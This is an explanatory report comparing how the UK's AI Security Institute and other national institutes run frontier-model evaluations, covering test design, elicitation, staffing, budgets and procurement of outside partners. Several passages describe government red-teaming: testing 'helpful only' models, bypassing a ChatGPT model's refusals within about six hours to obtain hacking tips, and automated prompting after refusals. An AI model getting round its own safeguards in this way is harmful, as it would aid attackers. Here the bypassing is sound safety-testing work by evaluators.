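# How governments organise outside technical partners for frontier AI evaluation: the UK's practice compared with other countries'

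## What a government evaluation of a frontier model consists of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The company that trains the model is its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many applications. Its examples, from March 2025, included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so a government that wants to test frontier models has to keep testing new ones as they appear.

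An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards stop it from helping with harmful requests. Governments took an interest in such tests in 2023, largely because the technology had surprised them. The UK government called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" in the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Rishi Sunak, who was Prime Minister at the time, later told reporters that he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year and that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Indian Express. The British state had almost nobody who could check such a claim. In June 2023 the department responsible for AI had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

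That November, the UK hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where nine AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, as Hogarth (2024) recorded in *Third progress report*. About half a year later, the Ada Lovelace Institute observed in *Safety first?* that governments outside the EU and China had so far chosen not to regulate advanced AI, and that several had set up testing institutes instead.

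The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce and began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT itself kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it was renamed and shifted its focus from bias towards cybersecurity and crime, according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). AISI advises but cannot approve or ban a model. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as a secondary check and not a regulator, said it did not aim to declare any system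 safe, and left responsibility for release with the developer.

### Preparing the test

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and a government wants to know whether it would help someone break into a company's network. Finding out takes ten pieces of work: choosing the risk, designing the tasks, building the test environment, setting a human baseline, obtaining the model, eliciting its capabilities, running the tests, interpreting the results, reporting them, and deciding what follows. One organisation can do all ten, or several can share them, and the answers to most practical questions about outside partners depend on who does which.

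"Cyber" is too broad a risk to test, so the evaluator has to decide who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and how the model's help would lead to damage. The AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, calls this risk modelling and notes that it often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. A government is more likely than a private firm to hold such information. The choice of attacker then shapes the test. If the concern is a novice, the prompts should resemble a novice's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. The evaluator should also decide in advance which results would be alarming, though AISI described such thresholds as a long-term goal.

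Evaluators must then turn the attack into tasks that a model can attempt. According to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), experts at the security company Trail of Bits did this before the Bletchley summit by breaking a cyber attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out of the network. A task can be a written question with a marking scheme. It can also be a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find an item hidden on a target computer and software can score the result automatically. Long tasks with many steps look more like real attacks, but if a model fails at the third step of thirty, evaluators learn little unless the scoring gives credit for partial progress. AISI also found that the same model could do well in one area of cyber work and badly in another, so a poor score in one area does not rule out strong ability in others.

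Evaluators cannot test a model's attacks on a real company, so they build an environment for it. For a network attack, this is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an AI agent attempts a multi-step attack. The model also needs scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it run commands, read the output and recover from errors. AISI writes its tests in Inspect, its own software for building, running and scoring evaluations, which it made open source in 2024. Inspect includes components for prompting a model, giving it tools, holding a long exchange with it and having a second model grade the answers, but someone still has to supply the attack scenario and know what a good answer looks like. Because Inspect is open source, an institute and an outside firm can write tests in the same format and run each other's.

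A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, according to The Indian Express. Without the 20-hour figure, a minister would learn very little from hearing that a model had completed 32 steps. A baseline can change a good deal depending on how expert the human testers are, how long they get, whether they may use the internet, and whether they are paid to do well.

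A human uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. In the Trail of Bits exercise, experts judged the model's performance on each task, but nobody measured what a novice could do unaided. The finding that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks therefore rested on expert opinion.

### Testing the model

The steps so far don't require the new model, but the next step is to obtain it, and the developer controls that. Ideally the evaluator gets pre-deployment access, which means permission to test the model before its release. In the UK this depends on voluntary agreements. The kind of access matters as much as the timing. The public version of a model may refuse to help with the attack, and the evaluator then doesn't learn what the model could do if someone got round the refusal. The AI Security Institute therefore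 wants a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model decline harmful requests, as well as the version the public will get. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and have regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers.

Elicitation means using prompting, tooling and tuning to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. A model might stall at step nine of the network attack only because it had no tool for reading large files, which a determined criminal could fix in a weekend. Evaluators can also overstate a model's abilities by tuning it on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate sets for tuning and measurement. AISI has also admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that it had elicited everything a well-motivated attacker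 could.

Evaluators may bypass a model's safeguards to measure the capability underneath, which is part of elicitation, or to test the safeguards themselves. The Indian Express reported that in 2026 an AISI team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

How long the runs take depends on how much human labour goes into them. In its first year AISI piloted three tiers of testing, which it described as a work in progress:

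| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out harmful behaviour, and sometimes a human uplift study | Several weeks |

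A worrying result in a lower tier of tests triggers the next tier. This approach is vulnerable to false negatives, because a model that wrongly passes the lighter tests never reaches the heavier ones. AISI treated the reliability of the lower tiers as an open scientific question. Release dates leave little time for testing, so AISI designed and reviewed the experiments and drafted the form of the report before the model arrived.

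### Using the results

If the model completes the whole attack in the cyber range, that is evidence that it can carry out the steps, but weaker evidence that it would get into a real company, particularly if nobody was defending the simulated network. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, partly because they do not mirror how people use a model and the grading can be wrong. When a second model grades open-ended answers, AISI calibrates that model's grades against those of human experts.

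Interpreting a result also means placing it in a trend. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, a closed model's result today is also a rough forecast of what an attacker could run privately within about half a year, without a developer monitoring the use.

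The results go to the developer, which needs enough detail to fix a fault, and to officials, who need to know what the fault means for the country. AISI publishes only part of its findings and keeps its methods confidential, because a developer that knew the test could prepare a model for it. That makes its public conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

In the UK, AISI never decides what happens after an evaluation. The developer decides whether to release the model, delay it or strengthen its safeguards, and ministers decide whether policy should change. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham had AISI publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks from AI. That day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI and offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI has no power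 to make developers accept that help.

### Who counts as a third party

Four groups could run the network-attack test: the developer's own staff, a firm the developer hires, the staff of a public institute such as AISI, or a contractor the institute pays. A contractor is an outside organisation that a government pays to build, run or support evaluations. All four groups could use the same tasks and software, but the arrangements would differ in who chose what to test, who paid for it and who could withhold the results.

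People use "third party" for several of these groups. Bommasani and colleagues call the developer the first party and its contractors second parties. They reserve "third party" for evaluators outside both groups, whose strength is that they have no commercial or contractual ties to AI developers. By this definition, a firm paid by the developer is not a third party. The AI Security Institute writes of evaluations by "governments or other third parties", which covers both state bodies and small non-profits. A developer that hires a testing firm can also truthfully call the firm a third party in the everyday sense, because the firm is a separate company.

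A contractor working for the institute is independent of the developer only if it has no other business with that developer, and it is not independent of the government.

"Third-party evaluator" can workably mean any evaluator separate from the developer, but people who use the term should say which kind they mean and who is paying. "Partner" needs the same care. In February 2024 AISI counted 22 partner organisations, but that figure does not show which of them it paid or which of the ten functions each performed.

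### What pulls against what

A government setting up a programme to evaluate frontier models wants officials who understand the tests, outside testers who are independent of the developers, and early access to models with their safeguards turned off. Pursuing any one of these makes the other two harder to achieve.

Governments need time to build their own evaluation teams. AISI took three years, with unusual political backing, to grow from a single researcher to more than 100 technical staff. Hiring contractors is faster, but an institute that could not design a network-attack test itself will struggle to tell whether a contractor has designed a good one. The skills are also scarce, and developers want them too, so a firm that tests models for a government one month may be selling the same service to a developer the next. A strict government could refuse to hire such firms, but it would then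 have fewer to choose from, and those might never have handled an unreleased model.

Developers give governments access to unreleased models voluntarily, and each contractor that joins a test adds people who might leak a model. Good elicitation also depends on talking to the developer's engineers, so an evaluator that keeps more distance from the developer may measure the model less well.

Technical capacity can sometimes help a government evaluator get access to models. The Indian Express reported that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of fears about its hacking abilities, and that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI's technical strength probably contributed. But the decision was still Anthropic's, and a developer that chooses its evaluators can also stop giving one access.

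## Deciding which work to keep inside government

A government that wants to test frontier models must first decide which parts of the work its own staff will do. If officials leave one contractor to choose the risk, write the tasks, run them and interpret the scores, they cannot check its conclusions. But no government employs every specialist that a full set of tests needs. The UK has built a large team of civil servants who design, run and interpret tests, with support from outside firms and researchers. The United States has so far funded a much smaller team.

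### What AISI and CAISI cost

Press comparisons may overstate the funding gap between the two countries. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, compared with about $10 million "this year" for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. The ratio is 48 to one, but the US figure covers a single year, and the article gives no period for the UK figure.

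DSIT, the department that housed AISI until July, gives a better figure in its annual report. It set aside £240 million for the institute within its research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year (DSIT, 2026). *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint, put the annual budget at about £66 million. The £360 million may be everything the government had committed since 2023. That would leave £120 million for the first three years, which is plausible for a body that started with almost no staff, but this is an inference.

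The government announced a top-up, also of £120 million, on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so the May article can't have included it. If the government spreads the new money over the same four years, AISI's average rises to £90 million a year. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the top-up within a package of more than £415 million for AI security, most of which goes to other projects, such as a biosecurity laboratory and a national cyber shield.

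The American figure is also somewhat uncertain, because sources differ slightly. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reports that Congress allowed "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts CAISI at $11 million and reports a request for $28 million in the following year.

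AISI has about $80 million a year at The Indian Express's exchange rate, roughly seven times CAISI's $11 million. If Congress grants the request, the ratio will fall below three, leaving aside the October top-up. CAISI may also get help from colleagues paid from outside its own budget line, since Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

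The staff figures don't match either. DSIT counted "over a 100 technical staff", while The Indian Express's figure of roughly 100 was for all employees. AISI also employs policy specialists and operational staff, so its total headcount must be higher than its technical one. DSIT's figure is safer to quote, as long as it is described as technical staff. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. NIST's budget presentation lists funding but not posts, so it can't be used to compare headcounts.

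### Pay and recruitment rules

British civil service rules limit what a department can pay and how it can hire, so AISI needed exceptions to both, as well as funding, to build this team.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hires technical staff outside the pay framework that covers other digital and data jobs in government. Its job advert, *Expression of Interest*, offers salaries between £65,000 and £145,000, each made up of a base and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution, 28.97%, applies only to the base, so a top-level post costs about £20,000 a year less than if the whole salary were pensionable. A senior engineer can earn as much as one of DSIT's directors general, who received between £140,000 and £145,000 in 2025–26. AI companies pay far more. According to The Indian Express, many of AISI's staff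 turned down packages worth millions to do what some called a government "tour of duty".

The hiring exception needed a regulator's agreement. By law, the civil service must appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, but section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment when the needs of the service justify it. AISI went to the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a "class approval". The Commission approves a type of role and a way of recruiting for it, and the department can then appoint people who fit those terms without seeking approval for each one. AISI had to put candidates through several technical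 and behavioural interviews and report its appointments. The Commission allowed a small number of appointments at first and raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people who joined AISI in this way and whose appointments the Commission learned of between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several software and research engineers. All 15 appointments were temporary, for 24 months. The list covers only people with the pay or grade of the second tier of the senior civil service, so it does not show how AISI filled its junior posts.

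Hiring without open competition risks favouritism, which the interviews, the reporting and the published names are meant to limit. The Commission considers the pilot a success and has extended the approach to other organisations. Its account shows that AISI could hire people quickly enough, but not whether they were better than those an open competition would have found. A country with similar rules on public employment should look for an equivalent exemption before it announces how many people it will hire, because a generous budget won't help if a job offer takes five months.

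### Where governments put the institute

The host organisation largely determines whose pay scales and hiring rules apply. Governments have chosen quite different hosts:

| Country | Form | Host or members |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Directorate of a ministry | DSIT, then the Cabinet Office from July 2026 |
| United States | Unit in a standards agency | NIST |
| Japan | Institute hosted by a public agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
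| Singapore | Institute hosted by a university | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | Institute hosted by a research institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| France | Federation of existing bodies | The national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a digital regulation unit |
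| Canada | Hub with outside research partners | The federal innovation ministry, with the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council |
| India | Hub with outside research partners | The government's IndiaAI Mission, with academic institutions |
| Australia | New institute in a ministry | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

Except for the British row, these are the arrangements each institute started with. Governments move these bodies around, so anyone planning to copy an arrangement should check its current form with the institute. At the end of November 2026, the AI Security Institute's website still called it a directorate of DSIT, more than four months after the move. The Canadian and American institutes share the initials CAISI, so a figure for "CAISI" may need checking to see which one it refers to.

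A ministry directorate has close access to the people who make decisions. AISI advertises "direct lines to No. 10" to job applicants, and its chair and directors can brief ministers without going through another agency. It can also draw on its parent department, DSIT. The job advert *People Operations Lead* describes an HR team that AISI directs itself, with expert support from DSIT. Being part of a ministry also exposes AISI to politics. Ministers can move, rename or redirect a directorate without a vote in Parliament, and the UK government has done all three to AISI within two years. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. If Parliament ever gives someone the power to block a model, it will be fair to ask whether the testers should report to the minister who also wants investment from the developers.

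CAISI is part of NIST, which has a long record in measurement and whose standards carry weight with industry. But it competes for money inside a shrinking agency. The 2027 budget request would more than double CAISI's funding while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI also has no law of its own. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would give it one. The bill text (House Science Committee, 2026) provides for a study of whether CAISI should become an agency of the Department of Commerce, with recommendations on its powers and funding. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but left the amount open (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

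Japan, Singapore and South Korea each placed its institute in an organisation that already had a payroll, computers and technical staff, which saves much time. A university can usually recruit researchers more freely than a ministry, and its staff expect to publish. But it has weaker ties to the intelligence agencies, and its researchers may depend on grants or equipment from the companies whose models they test.

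France went further and created no new employer. The participating bodies keep their own staff and pool their work, so the state gets cybersecurity experts and measurement scientists from the first day. This arrangement is harder to manage when a developer offers a model for two weeks and four organisations have to agree whose staff will set aside other work. In Canada and India, a central office works with outside researchers. This suits a country whose experts are mostly in universities, but the central office still needs someone who can judge the quality of the work.

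Australia set up its institute after other countries had, so it could look at theirs first. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, met government leaders there in 2025, and the institute opened in 2026, according to The Indian Express. Like the UK, Australia put its institute in a ministry.

### The case for in-house staff

The usual reasons for keeping work inside government are continuity, access to secrets, and the ability to judge what a contractor delivers. The UK's experience supports some of these reasons much more strongly than others.

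Continuity matters because a single score is hard to interpret on its own. AISI can report that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed only because it tested a series of models in comparable ways. But in-house staff don't guarantee continuity. The 15 appointments on the Commission's list last two years each, and people who think of the job as a tour of duty intend to leave. AISI's leadership has also changed quickly. In May 2026 it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's new role. By the end of November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Internal auditors found that the departure of experienced people had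 affected the stability of controls across DSIT.

When people leave AISI, the Inspect software, the private task sets and the records of earlier runs remain. A government can own all of these even if a contractor built them, provided the contract says so. The need for continuity is therefore a reason to own the tests, but only a weak reason to employ everyone who writes them.

The need for classified threat information is a better argument for keeping work inside government, though it applies to fewer posts than people tend to assume. Somebody has to know what real attackers are trying to do and which steps hold them back, and in biology or cyber work the intelligence agencies often hold that knowledge. AISI does keep this work in-house. Its staff include people from those agencies, and in *Workstream Lead*, an advert for a senior research post, it asks for relationships with the national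 security community where the work requires them. But a government job doesn't automatically give someone access to classified files. For the technical posts in its general advert, AISI requires only a baseline check and a criminal record check, prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and asks for higher clearance in some roles. Governments can also clear contractors. The argument therefore justifies a small cleared group that chooses the risks and sets the pass marks, but the engineer who maintains the test software may never need to see the intelligence.

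The most convincing reason to keep in-house staff is that a government needs them to judge contractors' work. If officials hire a second firm to check the first, they still need to know whether the second firm is any good. A bad cyber test can look fine on paper. The model fails, the report is reassuring, and only someone who has built such tests will notice that the contractor did too little elicitation. AISI sensibly combines doing and supervising this work in one role. Its workstream leads develop evaluations themselves and, where appropriate, oversee research that outside teams deliver.

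It is less clear how many partners each of these people can supervise. In February 2024 AISI had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partner organisations, including Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, helping it build tests. That is about one researcher per partner, and AISI had also begun testing models before their release. Some partners may have needed little supervision, and Hogarth described the in-house team as building the tests with them, which makes the work easier to check than if partners had delivered finished tests. Still, the ratio suggests that AISI was relying heavily on outside judgement in its first year.

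### The case for buying

Under DSIT's rules, the department can hire consultants when it lacks the skills, when the task falls outside the core business of civil servants, or when it wants an independent view. The first reason often applies to AISI, but the second rarely does because testing models is its core business.

Some skills are so rare that a ministry cannot hire people who have them at a salary it can defend. A contractor can pay market rates and share one specialist among several clients. AISI has partly solved this problem by hiring specialists as temporary civil servants. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* explains that AISI made some short-term appointments because the people had skills not then available to the civil service. This works for machine-learning engineers, whom the institute can keep busy for two years, but works badly for a specialist in one family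 of industrial control systems whose advice it needs for three weeks. A contract makes more sense for that specialist, and a government that insists on employing everyone will probably leave risks involving those systems untested.

Hiring contractors lets a government start testing sooner, but in-house staff can work faster once they are in place. In the summer of 2023 the UK had almost no technical staff and a summit in November, so it hired Trail of Bits to build the cyber tasks. Recruiting and vetting an equally skilled team by then would have been very hard. In 2026 AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. AISI could have had access before the announcement, so the test may have taken longer than six days, but a government that first had to choose a supplier and agree confidentiality terms would have struggled to publish as quickly.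 AISI's in-house red team also carries out many of its attacks on model safeguards. The team writes its own software, which can send a model thousands of automated prompts after it refuses a request, and then works with the developer on repairs. Each new model is similar enough to the last for the team to reuse what it learned.

Permanent staff make least sense for short peaks of demand, because the government would have to keep paying them between peaks, when they had little to do. For example, evaluators might want ten skilled people to attempt the network attack that takes a human about 20 hours, to get a proper baseline. That is about 200 hours of work, more than five weeks full-time for one person, and the evaluators may want it all within a fortnight. Permanent staff suit a human uplift study even less, since it needs dozens of participants and perhaps a laboratory, and then nothing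 until the next study.

Both in-house teams and contractors need money for computing power. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model given more computing time can make more attempts at an attack, so the budget can change the result. If an in-house team can't afford longer runs, or a contractor on a fixed price has to pay for them out of its fee, the results will look reassuring only because the model was tested too little.

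### What £2.5 million a year would fund

A smaller country, or one starting a pilot, might have £2.5 million a year. AISI's advertised salaries give a rough idea of the staff this could pay for. The calculation below takes the middle of each pay range and adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary and employer's social security payments of 14.4% of full salary. The 14.4% is the ratio of social security costs to wages for permanent staff in DSIT's accounts. The calculation assumes that every post is full-time and filled all year, and that nothing is spent on offices, equipment, recruitment or computing.

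| AISI level | Mid-range salary | Pension | Social security | Cost of one post | Posts for £2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £70,000 | £11,500 | £10,100 | £91,600 | 27 |
| 4 | £90,000 | £13,700 | £13,000 | £116,700 | 21 |
| 5 | £110,000 | £17,900 | £15,800 | £143,700 | 17 |
| 6 | £130,000 | £21,600 | £18,700 | £170,300 | 14 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £21,600 | £20,900 | £187,500 | 13 |

The budget would cover 17 posts at the middle level, but that would leave no money for the computers the team needs for testing. A more realistic team might have one person at level 7, two at level 6, five at level 5, four at level 4 and two at level 3. Those 14 people would cost about £1.9 million, leaving roughly £600,000 for computing, equipment and everything else.

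A hundred technical staff at AISI would cost about £14 million a year at the level 5 rate, about a quarter of the institute's average budget of £60 million. Two hundred would cost less than half the budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing power and outside work. A country that copies AISI's headcount but budgets only for salaries will get a much weaker institute.

Fourteen good people could cover one risk area properly. For cyber risk, they could agree with the intelligence agencies on what the threat is, write a private set of tasks, adapt open-source tests in Inspect, improve the prompts and tools, run the tests, and explain the results to ministers. They could also write a specification for a contractor and check the work. The same team could not also cover biology, chemistry and the persuasion of voters, because each needs different experts. A large human uplift study would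 quickly use up the £600,000, and repeated long runs on an expensive model might too. Hiring more staff would not oblige a developer to hand over a model before its release.

The alternative is to keep a core team of five, with one person at level 7, two at level 6 and two at level 5. They would cost about £820,000, leaving nearly £1.7 million for contracts and computing. The team would choose which risks to evaluate, specify the work, decide whether to accept it, interpret the results and advise ministers. Contractors would build the tasks and test environments and provide the human participants. This arrangement could cover two or three risk areas instead of one, but in less depth, and it would depend more on whether good contractors exist.

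The weakness of a five-person core is that so few people hold the knowledge. In 2025–26, 12.8% of staff left DSIT's core department. At that rate, a team of 14 loses about two people a year and can usually cope. A team of five loses someone roughly every 19 months, and if that person is the only one who understands the cyber tests, the government must again accept a contractor's work on trust until it can hire a replacement. In the first year, when there is no team and the summit or model release is already scheduled, the core of five is still probably the better use of the money. After that, a government that buys the same test every few months should hire people to run it.

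## How the UK contracts outside organisations

Even a government with a strong evaluation team has to find, contract and pay outside specialists under procurement law. The UK started in 2023 with a group of partners that it announced quickly and described loosely. Since then, DSIT has bought outside work for AISI through several official routes. Its published notices show roughly what the work costs, how fast DSIT can buy it and, in some cases, how many firms wanted it.

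### The first partners

In September 2023, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its first outside partners. It argued that a neutral third party had to develop evaluations, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

The partners had quite different jobs. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic, would help assess risks just beyond the current frontier. The taskforce planned to involve the AI safety group Redwood Research and the research organisation RAND in that work too. Trail of Bits would study cyber risks. The two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways of governing new technology, would join the taskforce on secondment and design tests of AI's social effects. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, would mainly put the taskforce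 in touch with other scientists.

By late October Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific had brought the number of partners to nine. Advai and Faculty are British AI companies, and Gryphon was an American biosecurity consultancy. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added two more in its second progress report: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenMined, which builds software for managing access to data and models.

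"Partner" could therefore mean a consultancy, a pair of secondees or a useful set of contacts. Neither report gives a price, contract length or selection method for any of the eleven partners. Later notices list Faculty and RAND's European arm as paid contractors. With eight weeks to go, a loose arrangement made sense because a secondment or a few joint workshops can start before the contract is ready. Such an arrangement is a poor basis for work that lasts years, unless there is a written record of what each partner must do and who owns the results.

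### Direct awards

A direct award is a public contract given to one supplier without competition. It is usually the quickest formal route, and AISI used it early. On 15 January 2024, DSIT gave Pattern Labs, a security firm, a contract for cyber evaluation and advice, and work started on 1 February (DSIT, 2024).

The contract was initially worth £195,434. In April, DSIT changed the end date and raised the value to £293,151, an increase of exactly 50%. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which governed most public buying at the time, capped several kinds of mid-contract increase at 50%. This cap may explain the size of the increase, but DSIT gave no reason for the amount or for not holding a competition.

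Most new purchases now fall under the Procurement Act 2023, which normally requires a department to publish a transparency notice before it signs a direct award. The largest recent example is DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a four-year contract worth £10.5 million for the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. DSIT announced its intention to award the contract on 7 January 2026 and signed it two weeks later. It justified the award on the grounds that, for technical reasons, there was no competition and no reasonable alternative.

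The new centre will develop ways to test AI systems, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", which sounds close to AISI's own job. But the buyer is DSIT and the notice does not mention AISI, so the £10.5 million should not count towards AISI's outside spending. The published performance indicators mostly measure quantity, such as at least three research outputs a year, so the laboratory could meet them with research that nobody uses.

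A second direct award in 2026 does name AISI. In June DSIT (2026) published a transparency notice for a short-term contract with Avella Security, which was already providing security and programme support for the institute's work. The department justified the award by saying the work needed "immediate continuity". Buyers can easily end up giving an existing supplier the next contract, because pausing to run a competition would interrupt a project that the supplier's staff are already part of. Buyers can avoid this by starting the next competition well before the current contract ends.

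### Call-offs from a standing list

DSIT has bought much of AISI's outside research through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of pre-qualified suppliers from which public buyers can choose through quick competitions. The list (reference RM6200) covers artificial intelligence in general. The Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying agency, set it up for the whole public sector.

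A supplier can apply to join the list at any time and goes through the basic checks once. Open applications are useful in a field where a good firm may be only a year old. When DSIT needs something, it filters the list by category, sends the matching suppliers a specification and a deadline, scores their bids and signs an order form with the winner. The resulting contract is known as a call-off. The order form includes standard terms, such as those on insurance, personal data and the transfer of staff, so officials can concentrate on the specification and the payment schedule.

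In October 2024, DSIT (2024) awarded Faculty £298,630 to help AISI's safeguards team understand how attackers might get round a model's defences. The first version of the notice described the task in a single sentence. Officials replaced it the same day with a fuller one, DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), which describes Faculty's task as mapping the safeguards of selected closed-source AI systems and the ways of attacking them. They also raised the top of the advertised value range from £600,000 to £900,000 without explaining why.

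In August 2025 DSIT signed a contract worth up to £5 million with Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, to supply participants for AISI's human studies (DSIT, 2025). AISI planned about 20 human uplift studies, with an average of 200 participants for about four hours each. It also planned 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants for 10 to 90 minutes each.

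The uplift studies require about 16,000 hours of participants' time. If each of the 40 other studies used 1,000 people for the full 90 minutes, they would add 60,000 hours, and the contract would cost £66 per participant-hour. That is a lot for online volunteers, so the £5 million probably leaves room for much bigger studies (the notice allows up to 25,000 people in one) or for participants with rare skills. DSIT chose the supplier on price alone, which is reasonable for recruiting participants if the specification already sets out who they must be, but is a bad way to choose a supplier for its judgement.

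AISI has also used the list for research that involves no model testing. In December 2025 DSIT (2026) awarded RAND Europe £348,959 to work out how officials could monitor the risks of AI adoption in infrastructure such as energy and water. This research fits awkwardly on a list that departments mostly use to buy AI products. According to the order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), officials filtered suppliers by categories that included "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots", "Blue Light" (the emergency services) and "Health".

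The specification also gave a maximum budget of £350,000, and the winning price was £1,041 below it. When a buyer announces its budget, bidders tend to use all of it and compete on what they offer for the money. This can work well for research, where the buyer often knows what it can afford better than what the work should cost. However, the final price is weak evidence of whether someone else would have done the work for less.

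A contract described as a "call-off" may have been awarded without a competition. Contracts Finder, one of the two government websites that publish these notices, defines the procedure as "a mini-competition or direct purchase" from the list. Its notices for Faculty and RAND Europe give closing dates for bids but not the number of bids received.

### Paying an intermediary

By autumn 2024 AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations it had. DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small company, to administer a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities (DSIT, 2025). Commissioning the evaluations one at a time would have required a specification, a competition and a contract for each. The call-off contract with Smarter Society was worth £2.3 million and ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025.

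An intermediary like this can handle much of the paperwork and pay small research teams, and perhaps individuals, who would never apply to join a government supplier list. The drawback is that the public record doesn't cover the payments the intermediary makes. The notice does not show how much of the £2.3 million Smarter Society kept as its fee, how much it passed on, or to whom. On 5 November, two weeks after the contract began, AISI launched a bounty programme that offered rewards for new evaluations and scaffolding. The fund may have paid for those bounties, but the notice doesn't mention them.

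In December 2024 DSIT instead hired a broker, the large consulting company Capgemini, as AISI's "Strategic Business Partner" for £1.875 million (DSIT, 2025). AISI was signing up a series of partners to develop evaluations, and Capgemini's job was to explore the market and give advice, with an emphasis on "flexibility and pace".

The Capgemini contract lasted a little over three months. If DSIT paid the full value, it spent about £18,000 a day. That would be expensive for advice alone, so Capgemini may have passed some of the money to other suppliers, but there is no breakdown in the notice. A general consultancy can list firms that claim to test AI models, but the government's own technical staff still have to choose among them.

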